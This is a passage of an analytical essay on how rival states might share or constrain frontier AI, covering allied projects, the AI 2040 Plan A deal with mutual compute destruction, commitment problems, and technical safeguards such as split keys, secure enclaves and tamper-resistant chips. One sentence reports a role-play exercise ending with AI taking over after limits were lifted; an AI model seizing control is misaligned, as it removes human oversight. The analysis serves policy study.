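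The nearest American counterpart is Pax Silica, a US-led AI consortium that Washington moved to expand in June (Combs (2026), in *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*). It falls far short of a treaty that gives allies a veto over American models.

### What China would face

A weakness of all the plans that include the United States is that the allies might restrain their leader and still make the coalition as a whole more frightening to China than the United States alone. MacAskill wants the project to be far ahead of any competitor, with larger training runs, more talent and tighter control of chips. His companion note, *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, says that a large enough intelligence explosion could let the project achieve "complete world domination" unless others quickly stopped it.

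In the worked example above, suppose that American AI alone would cut China's later chance of winning a war from 0.5 to 0.3, and that the coalition's bigger lead would cut it to 0.2. Even if China could set the terms of any later bargain, waiting would be worth at most 3.7 to China against the coalition, compared with 4.6 against the United States alone. War now is worth 4, so in this case forming the coalition would cause the war.

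Allies could also make an immediate attack less attractive. If they lowered China's chance of winning a war today to 0.4, attacking now would be worth only 3 to China, and it would do better to wait. But Japan, Australia and most of the other proposed founders are already American allies, so joining an AI project would probably add less to their combined strength today than after AGI.

Belfield argues that an allied project would frighten China less than a national one. An American president could not easily, in secret, persuade several governments and companies to join a surprise attack. The members would also have to tell one another about large training runs, and could pass some of that information on to China. This is a real advantage if the main fear is a sudden attack. It does less to prevent the bad peace that Fearon's declining state fears, since American allies might well agree to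 drive a hard bargain over trade or territory.

MacAskill's answer is to give outsiders a stake. Countries in good standing would get part of the profits, cheap but restricted access to the AI, trade in AI products and a fair share of newly valuable resources. The project would also promise not to use AI to violate their sovereignty. This could be a good deal for a small country with no hope of building frontier AI, since the country would give up little and might otherwise get nothing.

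China would give up much more. To stay in good standing it would have to stop its own frontier training, which is its best protection if the project breaks its promises. With about a sixth of the world's people, it would receive only a little under 1% of the profits from the reserved shares, and the project could take away its good standing by a two-thirds vote. The access order of June 2026 shows how fast Washington can withdraw a benefit even from friends. The promise about sovereignty also faces the "power shift problem" that Patell and Guest describe.

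China could ask for more by joining as a member and buying some of the 23% on offer, which would bring votes and the right to buy frontier chips. But the nine founders would together hold 67%, just over two thirds. If they stayed united, they could pass any major decision against the votes of every other country, even if China bought all 23%, so China's influence would depend on splitting them.

If China refused and kept its own programme, it would lose its good standing and its AI-related trade with the coalition, perhaps including its supply of advanced chips. Those losses would speed up the decline it feared. One drawback MacAskill sees in an allied project is a greater risk of racing or conflict with China than under a project led by the United Nations. He still prefers the allied project, mainly because he thinks governments are more likely to agree to it.

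## The case for separate development under mutual power to stop it

Rivals may not need to build AI together if each can see what the other is building and stop it. Each country would keep its own companies and models but give up most of its secrecy and let its rival hold the means to wreck many of its computers.

The most detailed plan of this kind is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026). It describes, year by year, how the United States and China make a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Its six authors, including former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, recommend this course rather than predict it. They put the chance of something like it happening at 5% to 20%, according to 80,000 Hours' July 2026 interview with Kokotajlo, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

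### The deal, step by step

The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains the steps in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments would first take joint control of the supply of new chips. Only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories make them, so the governments could restrict sales to licensed customers, and inspectors from both countries could check the shipments.

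The governments would then look for existing chips. Most are in data centres too large to hide easily, and sales records would lead to many of the others. The AI Futures Project estimates that this search would find 98.5% of them. Each country would move its chips to licensed sites that the other could inspect, where equipment would monitor what the computers are doing. Alexander thinks this equipment would take one or two years to get ready.

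Kokotajlo worries that, because of chip smuggling, even the Chinese government may not know where all the chips in China are. If so, it could not prove that it was hiding nothing, even if it sincerely wanted a deal.

The deal could survive some hidden chips. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project using the missing 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. This is a guess about how far clever research can make up for a lack of hardware, and it could be badly wrong. Kokotajlo replies that if a secret project could succeed in two years with so few chips, the main AI companies could do it in a few months, which would make the current race even more dangerous. That is a good reason to want a deal, but it doesn't make one easier to enforce.

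Companies would also have to publish their research as they did it, including their training methods and a running record of the work in their research data centres. Customers' conversations would stay private. Kokotajlo prefers this to monthly inspections, because a company could start something dangerous as soon as the inspectors left, or pass it off as safety research. Rival companies would have the expertise and the motive to notice such work. Each country could also look at the other's computers to check for a secret, better model, which is the worry that motivates Goldstein and Salib's joint laboratory.

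Finally, both countries would cap AI capabilities and raise the cap together, at the same rate. Each would regulate its own companies. In the mid-2030s they would pause at AI about as able as the best human experts and use it, under heavy guard, to work out how to make superintelligence safe. The pause could last as long as this work took, but Alexander doubts the deal would hold for many decades. He notes that the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years.

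### Mutually assured compute destruction

A deal that lasted a few years and then collapsed might leave the world in more danger than no deal. The two countries would keep building data centres while holding back research, so a new race would start with far more compute. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson estimates that an intelligence explosion that would have taken a year at the start of the deal would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, and the AI Futures Project assumes that each tenfold increase makes an explosion about five times faster. A country that broke the deal could also use any published techniques that regulators had banned.

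The AI Futures Project's answer is "mutually assured compute destruction". Each country would be able to destroy the data centres that the other had built since the deal, so that a breakdown would return both to roughly the compute they had before it. Kokotajlo describes two ways to arrange this and would use both:

- New American chips would stop working unless they kept receiving codes from China, and new Chinese chips would need codes from the United States. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes a chip design that could work this way.
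- The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would build its own in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each could send troops to seize the other's sites. Kokotajlo expects the owners to destroy their own chips first, which would have the same result.

Someone might find a way to hack the codes, but it is hard to fake the location of a data centre. Building abroad should also make war less likely, since a Chinese missile strike on data centres just outside Washington could easily start one. The host countries would have to agree, and Kokotajlo thinks some would welcome the money and the power over the machines. But *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Kyle Corbitt, who can't imagine Canadian voters allowing thousands of Chinese data centres.

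The destruction is mutual only because each side expects the other to retaliate. The arrangement also gets harder with more than two powers. Davidson points out that if China could reach some of Europe's data centres and the United States could reach the others, the United States would have to rely on China to destroy the ones it could not reach itself. China and Europe could then break the deal together, and the United States might be unable to stop them.

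### Who decides what is too dangerous

The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) objects that the plan has a lot of detail about destroying computers but almost none about settling disagreements before that point. For example, in the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning while it works. Chinese regulators think this is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The American president calls Xi Jinping, they threaten each other, and Xi eventually agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too.

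The critic says an agreement should narrow what states can fight over, as the World Trade Organization's dispute procedures are supposed to do, but under this one whoever has more bargaining power gets their way. The critic also doubts that the lack of a dispute procedure is an oversight, because a procedure that suited the United States would tend not to suit China, and neither would want to give other countries the deciding vote.

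In the comments below the essay, the critic raises two more objections. First, a state could use its power over the other's computers for reasons unrelated to AI safety. If China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, for example, China might gain by provoking the destruction of both countries' computers. Second, nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect a missile launch, whereas the signal that AI had become dangerous would be more like a consensus among experts who often disagree.

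Kokotajlo replied that the team had debated how much structure to include, and that he would gladly accept a better procedure if someone proposed one. Even without one, he thinks open research and the threat of destruction are a big improvement on the present situation. The critic answered that the lack of structure would keep governments from signing, because a rival's kill switch would be a definite new danger to them, while the danger from AI is vague.

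I think the critic is right about this, even if Kokotajlo is right that the deal would be better than a race. -> 

A government deciding whether to sign would need to know how it could win an argument without wrecking its own economy.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo says more about the other two objections. He wants any state that starts the destruction to suffer heavy losses itself, so that no state does it over a tariff. States would handle lesser disputes through ordinary diplomacy. On unclear signals, his biggest concern is that regulators will approve something dangerous. He says open research at least gives regulators more information and lets outsiders challenge them.

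The heavy losses would deter a state that expected to lose as much as its rival, but not one that expected to lose much less. In the critic's example, though, China would also fall much further behind in AI. Davidson notes that countries would keep their pre-deal level of compute in "cold storage", which the threat would not reach. In the scenario, China has a little over half as much compute as the United States in 2040, but only a tenth as much in cold storage. China would have to think that its other industrial strengths mattered more than this loss.

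### Whether a state would carry out the threat

The threat is also less believable because carrying it out would be so damaging. Under nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation keeps a country from attacking. Davidson points out that here, the same fear would discourage a country from punishing the one that broke the deal.

Suppose that a state values its new compute at 2 and avoiding domination at 5, and that destroying its rival's data centres would remove the danger of domination completely. The state should destroy them only if it thinks the chance of being dominated is above 40%. If the economy comes to depend more on AI and the value of the compute doubles to 4, the chance has to be above 80%. A rival could therefore take bigger risks each year without being punished.

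Kokotajlo accepts that a new American president might decide superintelligence was now safe and go ahead, while other countries were too unsure of the danger to destroy their own economies over it. He argues that the world would still have gained several years to study the problem. But during those years countries would also have added the compute that makes the final race so fast, and Davidson thinks even a few days of hesitation could be fatal. The country that broke the deal could copy its model weights elsewhere before it lost its data centres.

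Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems carry out the destruction without human approval. This would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then destroy much of the world economy. He leans towards a different plan: countries stop building new data centres and allow software to improve slowly. If that deal broke down, they would need time to build more compute. Kokotajlo calls this reasonable, but points out that nobody can uninvent an algorithm.

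The AI Futures Project has also tried the plan in about ten role-playing exercises, which went better on average than its exercises without a deal. This is weak evidence, because the players began by assuming that both countries wanted a deal. Some of the exercises still ended badly. In one, the countries limited compute without opening up their research, and made little progress on safety. A new administration then lifted the limits, and AI took over.

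### Other ways to hold the off-switch

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, proposed in 2025, is a looser version of the idea. It rests on the prediction that great powers will sabotage any rival AI project that threatens to dominate them, with or without a treaty. They might start with cyberattacks and escalate to missiles. Governments could make this less dangerous by announcing in advance what they would respond to, building data centres far from cities and letting rivals see inside them. They might also put jointly controlled off-switches on the most threatening projects. An off-switch would protect a frightened state only if that state could use it alone, because a rival that was breaking the rules would never agree to shut down its own project.

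A multi-sovereign proposal from 2026 is closer to a joint project. An international body would gather most frontier compute at a few remote sites and oversee AI development there. It could punish a member in stages, first by restricting its access to the best models and later by cutting its compute. These penalties would provide some of the steps that Plan A lacks. States could still stop the body. A fraction of the members, perhaps 30%, could together switch off the computers, and a state with suitable weapons could attack a site alone.

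The low threshold would make it hard for a majority to protect a dangerous project, but it would also make the switch easier to misuse. In a body with ten members, any three could threaten to turn off the computers to get their way on something else.

### What the rivals would share

Under Plan A, the United States and China would share knowledge, and each could stop the other's development, but they would have no common model or owner. This avoids some of the hardest parts of a joint laboratory. OpenAI and DeepSeek would not have to merge, and neither government would have to trust a system built partly by the other's engineers. If the deal ended, each country would still have its own models and staff.

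The United States would still give up much of its lead, because Chinese companies could read everything American companies published. It would keep more compute than China, but Davidson worries that if the deal failed and nobody destroyed anything, China would be better placed to win the race than it is today. An American government that rejected OpenSeek to protect its lead would have a similar reason to reject Plan A.

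The power to stop a rival is also much cruder than joint custody. A partner with joint custody could block anyone from using a model to design weapons and still let hospitals run it. Under Plan A, if persuasion and sanctions failed, a country could stop the weapons work only by destroying the data centres, including those the hospitals used.

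## The case that partners will not stay bound

Joint custody works only while the partners cooperate, and sceptics think at least one of them would stop. A strong state that agrees to share its AI promises to give up an advantage it could regain by breaking the agreement. Its rival has as much reason to doubt that promise as to doubt a promise of restraint, so the joint project has the same commitment problem it was meant to solve.

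A treaty cannot solve this by itself, because no court can force a great power to comply. Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) divides cooperation between states into two problems. States first have to agree on terms, and then each has to keep to them when only the loss of future cooperation deters cheating. States that expect to deal with each other for a long time have more to lose by cheating, but they also have more reason to hold out for better terms, since they will live with the result for longer. AI could make both problems worse, because the terms might last indefinitely and a state that took the joint system for itself might never need its partners again.

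### Three ways out

The most direct way for a member to break out is to seize sole control of the joint system, its data centres or its weights. The state that hosts the machines could do this with its own police. A member could also run a parallel project at home and save its best ideas for it. Or it could leave once its scientists had learned enough, and build its own AI.

These exits worry different members. Seizure is the main danger for a state that does not host the machines. The risk that members will learn and then leave falls mostly on the lead state, whose knowledge they would take home. That knowledge would give the declining state some protection, since a country that can build its own AI is harder to dominate. A project that teaches its members a lot may therefore reassure the weaker side while giving the stronger side a reason not to join.

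### How much risk peace can survive

The worked example from the start shows how safe from seizure a project would have to be. Suppose the project keeps the declining state's chance of winning a war at 0.5, but the rising state has a probability q of seizing the system before the next period and cutting that chance to 0.1. War next period would be worth 4 to the declining state without a seizure and nothing after one. If the rising state then concedes only what the declining state could get by fighting, waiting is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 4 × (1 − q). War now is worth 4, so peace requires q to be no more than about one in six.

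Over a ten-year period, the limit allows a risk of about 1.8% a year. It also covers any other breach that would do as much damage, so three separate breaches, each with a 6% chance over the period, would slightly exceed it.

The limit is much looser if the declining state gets the better side of the bargain, as in Powell's version. It also depends on how much the seizure achieves:

| Declining state's chance after a seizure | Highest safe risk if the rising state sets the terms | Highest safe risk if the declining state sets the terms |
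|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 17% | 67% |
| 0.2 | 22% | 89% |
| 0.3 | 33% | Any |
| 0.4 | 67% | Any |

A project can therefore become safer without making seizure any less likely. If every member kept a recent model and enough chips to run it, whoever seized the project would gain less, and the others could tolerate a greater risk of seizure. But the declining state would act on its own estimate of that risk, and it would have no record of similar projects to base the estimate on. A nervous government could easily put the risk above one in six.

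### When the host needs its partner less

Mining companies have long faced a version of this problem. The economist Raymond Vernon called it the "obsolescing bargain" in 1971, and *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) explains how it works. Before a company invests, it can choose between several countries, so a government that lacks the skills to extract its own minerals has to offer good terms. Once the company has built the mine, it can't take it away. As local people learn the business, the government needs the company less and starts to ask for more, and it may raise taxes or take the mine.

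The American companies Anaconda and Kennecott had developed an experienced Chilean staff, as Norman Gall wrote in the magazine *Dissent*. Chile nationalised their copper mines in 1971. Theodore Moran compared the two companies in *Transnational Strategies of Protection and Defense by Multinational Corporations* (1973). Kennecott, which had built up allies in Chile and abroad, got nearly full compensation, while Anaconda, which had no allies in Chile, got nothing. Kennecott still lost its mines, but its allies made the takeover much more expensive.

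The pattern is strongest in natural resources. *Resource Based FDI and Expropriation in Developing Economies* (Hajzler, 2011) found that mining and petroleum make up a larger share of the foreign investments governments seize than of foreign investment overall. *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector* (Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin, 2011) found that from 1960 to 2006, governments were more likely to nationalise oil when prices were high and political institutions were weak.

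This is slightly puzzling, because a government could get much of the extra money and keep the company's expertise by agreeing in advance on a tax that rises with the oil price. *High oil prices and return resource nationalism*, a VoxEU article by the same economists, explains that the company can't hold the government to such a contract, because the government is both a party to it and its enforcer. In June 2007, when oil was expensive, ExxonMobil and ConocoPhillips had to abandon investments worth billions of dollars in Venezuela. Other companies stayed but gave up their controlling stakes.

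A state that hosts a joint AI project would also be both a party to the agreement and its enforcer. If it behaved like these governments, it would be most likely to seize the system just after a breakthrough had suddenly made it more valuable.

Foreign manufacturers kept their bargaining power better than foreign mining companies did. In *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, Kobrin (1987) studied 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 countries. Where technology was mature, power could shift to the host government. Where technology kept changing and the factory belonged to an integrated global business, the company lost power very slowly and could even gain it. Eden and colleagues describe this pattern among foreign carmakers in Mexico. The government had the most power when the carmakers wanted to enter its market. After that,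 the carmakers built ties with local suppliers, and the promise of more technology kept Mexico interested in them.

So a partner is safest while it supplies something that the host will need again. In a joint AI project, members would supply several things, and some of them would lose their bargaining value faster than others:

| Input | Likely supplier | When it stops giving the supplier leverage |
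|---|---|---|
| Money | All members | Once the members have paid for the data centres |
| Research knowledge | Mainly the lead state's companies | Once the other members' scientists have learned it, or AI can do the research |
| Chips and chipmaking machines | Mainly the United States and its allies | Once the host can make its own, or already has enough to finish the system |
| Sites, power and guards | The host state | Perhaps never, since the host's hold grows as the project builds more there |

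The host's need for new chips looks like the best protection against seizure, but only while progress is fast enough to make the next delivery important. Chips wear out and newer ones are much better, so a host that seized a data centre today would soon fall behind without new supplies. But if the seized AI could quickly design better AI for the chips the host already had, or help the host make its own chips, the supplier would lose its leverage when it needed it most.

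### Partners who learn and leave

A partner that mainly contributes knowledge to a business joint venture can become less needed as the other partner learns. Gary Hamel (1991), in *Competition for Competence and Inter-Partner Learning within International Strategic Alliances*, studied nine international alliances and found that some partners treated them as a race to learn. The faster learner came to depend less on the other and could demand better terms. Hamel warned against judging an alliance by how long it lasted, since a company that had learned what it wanted might be glad to leave.

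Andrew Inkpen and Paul Beamish (1997) made a related argument in *Knowledge, Bargaining Power, and the Instability of International Joint Ventures*. A foreign company often takes a local partner because it doesn't know the country. Once it has learned to operate there, it has less reason to share control, and the venture becomes unstable unless the local partner has something else to offer.

Many joint ventures break up. Beamish (1985) reported that about 45% of those in developing countries were unstable, compared with 30% in developed ones. Joel Bleeke and David Ernst, then at McKinsey, reported in 1995 that the median alliance lasted about seven years and that nearly 80% of joint ventures ended with one partner selling out. These figures don't show how often learning was the cause, and a sale can suit both sides. Unlike companies, rival states would have no courts to protect them and would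 have to worry that a partner might threaten their survival.

China's high-speed railways are an example of learning from foreign partners. From 2004 the railway ministry bought trains from foreign manufacturers on condition that they passed technology to Chinese companies. Under one contract for 60 trains, a group led by the Japanese company Kawasaki delivered three complete trains and six as kits, and its Chinese partner, Sifang, built the other 51. Within several years Sifang was making faster trains, and its parent company was competing for contracts abroad. Kawasaki complained that the new trains relied on its technology, while Chinese officials said their engineers had greatly improved it.

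Some of these partnerships were contracts rather than joint ventures, and not all ended badly for the foreign companies. The Canadian company Bombardier kept making trains in its joint venture with Sifang. But Kawasaki's experience is close to what an American government might fear from OpenSeek, since China could leave once its researchers had learned how to train the best models.

Because China would still need chips and newer knowledge, learning alone would probably not give it a decisive lead. It would mostly let China catch up, which is the project's purpose. An American government that had joined to prevent a war might accept this, but one that had joined because it expected to stay ahead would feel cheated.

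### Why shared ownership can help or hurt

Even partners who stay may contribute less than they could. The economists Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore modeled this between 1986 and 1990. In their models, partners can't write a contract that covers everything, so they invest first and bargain over the returns later. Ownership determines what each could do if the bargaining failed. Under joint ownership with mutual vetoes, neither could use the shared asset alone.

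Suppose that each of two partners can spend 3 a year on work that adds 5 to the value of a shared laboratory. Both investments are worth making. But with mutual vetoes the partners split the value evenly, so each gets back only 2.5 of the 5 it adds, and neither invests. Now suppose that one partner owns the laboratory and could get 4 from its own work even if the other walked out. It would bargain for that 4 plus half of the remaining 1, or 4.5 in total, so it would invest. The other partner still wouldn't. The net gain is therefore 2 a year under sole ownership, compared with zero under joint ownership.

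Maija Halonen (2002) showed in *Reputation and the Allocation of Ownership* that repeated dealings can reverse this result. If both partners invest 3 every year, they split 10 equally and each makes a profit of 2. A partner that stopped investing would save 3 and lose 2.5, so it would be 0.5 better off that year. But if this destroyed the other's trust, neither would invest again, and the partner that cheated would lose 2 in every later year. Under sole ownership, the two would still make 2 a year between them after a breach. Joint ownership can therefore be the best deterrent, because partners lose more under it when trust breaks down.

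This works only if the cheat will still need its partner later. If one breach ends the game, the cheat keeps its 0.5 and loses nothing afterward. Joint ownership might therefore hold fairly well while the project produced useful but ordinary models each year, but it would be much weaker once a single system could make one member dominant. Until then, the vetoes could also do harm by giving the lead state a reason to keep its best researchers at home.

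### Penalties that shrink

The members could agree on penalties for leaving, but in *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment could change a state's choice when its survival is at stake. They put their hopes in verification instead. It lets the other side see cheating and respond, though it does not in itself make cheating less attractive.

They think imperfect inspection would be enough because racing to superintelligence is so dangerous for everyone. In their illustration, two states that cooperate each get a payoff of 10, and two that race each get 1. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a state should cooperate if it thinks there is at least a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too.

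But the result holds only if a state does worse by cheating a cooperative partner than by cooperating. A member that thought it could safely control a stolen AI might value the theft at 12, not 2, and would then do better by cheating whatever its partner did. Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example of how a government might reason this way, in which the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence but a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. A government concerned only with its own survival would build it.

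Verification also works better against some exits than others. A parallel project needs time and a lot of computers, which gives inspectors a chance to find it and the other members a chance to react. Everyone might notice a seizure immediately, but too late to respond.

Penalties also face the "power shift problem" that Patell and Guest describe. In the worked example, seizure is worth 4 to the rising state, because the other state could then get nothing by fighting, instead of 4. A penalty of 5 would prevent it. If AI then made everything at stake ten times more valuable while the cost of war stayed the same, seizure would be worth 40, and a penalty of 5 would hardly matter.

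Patell and Guest consider whether the United States could put something valuable in escrow with a third party, which would return it only if the United States kept its word. The deposit could grow with the economy so that it did not become trivial. But if the third party returned it on a fixed date, an aggressive government could wait until then to break its word. They suggest placing AI chips in another country indefinitely while letting the United States use them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host country could seize or destroy the chips.

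A state with powerful enough AI might take its deposited chips back by force. It would have to seize them at the same time as it attacked its rival, because the host could destroy them at the first sign of trouble. This would make the attack harder, which is useful even if the threat of losing the chips would not be enough to deter it. The larger political problem is that a deposit big enough to matter would probably be more than any government would agree to hand over.

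### When sharing power can keep the peace

Sceptics can take this argument too far. States often bargain over things that make them stronger, such as territory, and nobody can guarantee that the stronger side won't ask for more. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, explains why these bargains do not always end in war. In the model, two states divide territory in each period, and the division determines who would win a war in the next. The stronger state demands the most that the weaker one would concede rather than fight.

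The demands can be very small. If a state's chance of winning a war equals its share of the territory, then with the cost of war and discount factor from the worked example, the stronger state would ask for only 1% of the total in the first period. It could ask for 10% at once if the territory had no effect on military strength. The weaker state resists large demands more firmly when the territory is a source of power, because giving it up has lasting consequences.

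But peace in this model may not protect the weaker state. The two sides settle into a rough balance if small gains in territory have little effect on the odds of winning. If the effect is large, each concession makes the next one harder to refuse, and the weaker state may slowly disappear without a war. A member of a joint AI project could lose its share the same way. If it let its partner have 1% more of the computers each year, it might never find a good moment to fight and might end up with almost none.

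Fearon's model, like Chadefaux's, can fail if the odds of victory jump. Fearon gives the example of two states separated by a river. Each can defend itself while it holds its own bank, but losing even a little of that bank would expose it to rapid conquest, so it may fight rather than give up a small piece of land there. Computing power is fairly easy to divide, since states can move chips a few at a time. A working copy of the best model's weights is more like the riverbank, because a member either has one or doesn't.

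Chadefaux's proof also requires that once the states agree on a division, neither can take more until the next round of bargaining. This condition is an even bigger problem for a joint project. It roughly holds for a scrapped battleship, which takes years to replace, but the sceptics' main worry is that it would not hold for a jointly held AI.

Chadefaux shows that a country may refuse to weaken itself to reassure one rival because this would leave it exposed to another. If China could veto American uses of a joint AI, for example, the United States might be unable to use it in a conflict with Russia. Leaders can also face opposition at home. In 1930, Japan's prime minister signed a naval arms agreement that many on the right considered treason, and he was the target of an assassination attempt that same year.

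Vetoes may still help. Fearon conjectures in a footnote that if both sides must agree to any change, a division will last as long as neither would rather fight than live with it. An even split meets this condition in the worked example, because both states prefer it to war. The veto would protect the weaker member even if small changes in the division had large effects on the odds. But this applies only if the stronger member cannot change the division alone, so the veto would have to be enforced on the machines and the weights themselves as well as written into the agreement.

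## Whether split keys and kill switches can enforce joint custody

A veto protects a weaker member only if the stronger one can't bypass it by taking the weights or the machines. Several technical tools might make such a seizure hard. Those that add little computing overhead still require members to trust a chipmaker or the country that hosts the data centre, and those that require the least trust are far too slow.

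### Splitting the key

The members could encrypt the weights and divide the key among themselves. With a threshold key, any k of the n members can rebuild it, but a smaller group cannot. The cryptographer Adi Shamir introduced the standard method in *How to Share a Secret* (1979).

Suppose the secret is 11, and any two of three members should be able to recover it. A computer picks a random number, here 5, and draws the line f(x) = 11 + 5x. It works modulo 17, which means that it keeps only the remainder after dividing by 17. Each member gets one point on the line:

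- The first gets f(1) = 16.
- The second gets f(2) = 21 − 17 = 4.
- The third gets f(3) = 26 − 17 = 9.

Two points determine a line. The line falls by 12 from the first share to the second, which is the same as rising by 5 modulo 17. The secret is one step before the first share, so it is 16 − 5 = 11.

The first member learns nothing about the secret from its share alone. A share of 16 could come from a secret of 11 and a step of 5, or from a secret of 10 and a step of 6. Each of the 17 possible secrets goes with exactly one step, and the computer was equally likely to pick any step, so more computing power would not help. Real systems use much larger numbers, and if k members have to agree, they use a curve that takes k points to determine.

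Members can also replace their shares without changing the secret. The line 11 + 2x gives new shares of 13, 15 and 0. A thief who combined the first member's old share with the second member's new one would calculate a secret of 0 instead of 11. So a thief has to steal enough shares before the next change.

MacAskill's plan for Forethought would, if technically feasible, split the key among the nine founders and require six of them to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights. Any four could therefore prevent decryption. But six allies could unlock the weights without the United States, even though its 52% of the votes lets it block any decision. They would also have somewhere to run the model, because half the project's compute would be outside the United States.

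Shamir's method can fix this by giving some members extra shares. If the United States held four shares, each of the eight allies held one, and decryption required nine, the allies could not decrypt without the United States, and the United States would need any five of them.

### Running a model without revealing it

The other half of the compute would be on American soil, which is a harder problem. A split key protects the weights in storage, but ordinary chips need the unencrypted weights to run the model. In Shamir's example, a company's cheque-signing machine rebuilds the key from three executives' cards, signs the cheque and destroys its copy of the key, so everyone has to trust the machine. The first time the founders unlocked a model to run it in a data centre in Virginia, the United States could copy the weights.

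The most practical defence is a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that even the computer's operator can't read or alter. The hardware encrypts the enclave's memory with keys the operator never has. It can also send outsiders a signed report of the software loaded in the enclave (remote attestation). Each founder could then release its share of the split key only to an enclave running software that all the founders had approved.

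*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found that enclaves now slow AI down very little, although a badly configured system can lose 30% to 40% of its speed. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) measured a slightly larger slowdown on an older chip. But Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, tested only the speed and assumed the security worked. The signed reports also depend on the manufacturers, Intel and Nvidia. Both are American, so China would have to trust them not to sign false reports if the US government told them to. A host state could also spend years attacking the chips in its own building.

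Another approach is to make sure that no member ever has the whole model. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage et al., 2026) describes a system that gives each participant a few of the model's layers, the stages that its calculations pass through. The system also keeps changing the layers in ways that cancel out, so that a thief can't assemble the model by stealing layers one at a time. Suppose one layer doubles a number and the next triples it, so together they multiply it by 6. If the first layer switches to multiplying by 10 and the second to multiplying by 0.6, the result is the same. But a thief who combined the old first layer with the new second one would get a model that multiplies by 1.2 instead of 6.

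This method assumes that no participant has more than a small share of the machines. If the United States had half of them, it might hold every layer. A treaty could instead put the first half of the layers only in the United States and the rest only abroad. Generating each token (a word or piece of a word) would then require a round trip across the border. Signals take about 70 milliseconds to travel from New York to London and back, so a single conversation could produce at most about 14 tokens a second, which would be fast enough for a lot of work.

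The United States would still have half the model and could try to rebuild the rest. When Long and colleagues combined layers from different times, repairing the model took at least 60% as much training data as starting from scratch. Needing that much data would stop a volunteer with a few machines but might only delay a superpower.

Members could also split every number in the weights into shares and have separate servers calculate on the shares without combining them. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) speeds up a two-server version of this. It normally treats the weights as public, but its method can also work with secret ones. The method is safe only if the two servers don't collude. That suits rivals like the United States and China fairly well, since they would have little reason to pool their shares. But it also assumes that both servers follow the rules, which a state that wanted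 to cheat would not do.

Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate on data that it can't read. In September 2026, Themis, an open-source system from Fan, Chen and colleagues, took 366 seconds to process a 128-token prompt with a fairly small model. Two months later, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a different method to do this in about a quarter of the time on the same type of chip. Writing an answer takes much longer. At the speed reported in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026), a 100-token reply from a tiny model would take about 15 hours.

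| Method | What the researchers ran | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Secure enclaves, newer chips (Asad and Grunseid) | Large models on up to eight Nvidia B200s | 1–3% slower in use, 10–13% slower in training |
| Secure enclaves, older chips (Chrapek and Copik) | Models on Nvidia H100s | 4–8% slower in use |
| Layers split across sites (Long and colleagues) | Models of up to about 1 billion parameters | 3% more delay in use, 1.6% more time in training |
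| Secret shares on two servers (Ma and colleagues) | GPT-Neo, a small model | 5.1 seconds for 128 tokens |
| Encrypted prompt, reading only (You and colleagues) | Llama-3-8B on eight H100s | 25.3 seconds for 128 tokens |
| Encrypted prompt, writing (Kanpak and Unat) | GPT-2 small on one H100 | 544 seconds per token |

The overheads in the table are not directly comparable, because the models and tasks differ so much. As a rough guide, *LLM-Redactor* (2026) puts fully encrypted use of a large model at 10,000 to 100,000 times slower than normal. Even with that slowdown, Fan and colleagues' system would not provide joint custody, because it encrypts the user's prompt but leaves the weights readable on the server. Encrypting the weights too would make it slower still. *From Models to Services* (2026) describes an earlier three-server system that could hide a 7-billion-parameter model's inputs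 but took about five minutes per token.

For now, members who wanted to use a frontier model every day would have to rely on enclaves, perhaps also splitting the model's layers between countries.

### Chips that enforce an agreement

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes going beyond enclaves and building the members' rules into the chips. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed case with a second processor that checked everything going in and out. If someone tampered with the case, the device would erase its secret keys, and it could also destroy the chip by blowing internal fuses. The design would be public so that rivals could inspect it.

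The second processor could enforce rules that several states had to sign. It might block large training runs that lack joint approval, or let weights leave the chip only if they are encrypted for other approved chips. The leading state could also put its model on sealed chips in a rival's territory. The rival could then use the model privately, with no risk of losing access, but couldn't copy or change it. This would make a seizure of the main data centres less dangerous.

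Petrie and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that good enough physical security and verification could take several years to develop, and Patell and Guest repeated this estimate in February 2026. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, list possible routes, from new chip designs to software changes. In early 2025 Nvidia's enclaves could not protect a job that ran on several chips, but Asad and Grunseid have since tested them on eight chips. Building a physical case that can resist a government's best laboratories is probably much harder.

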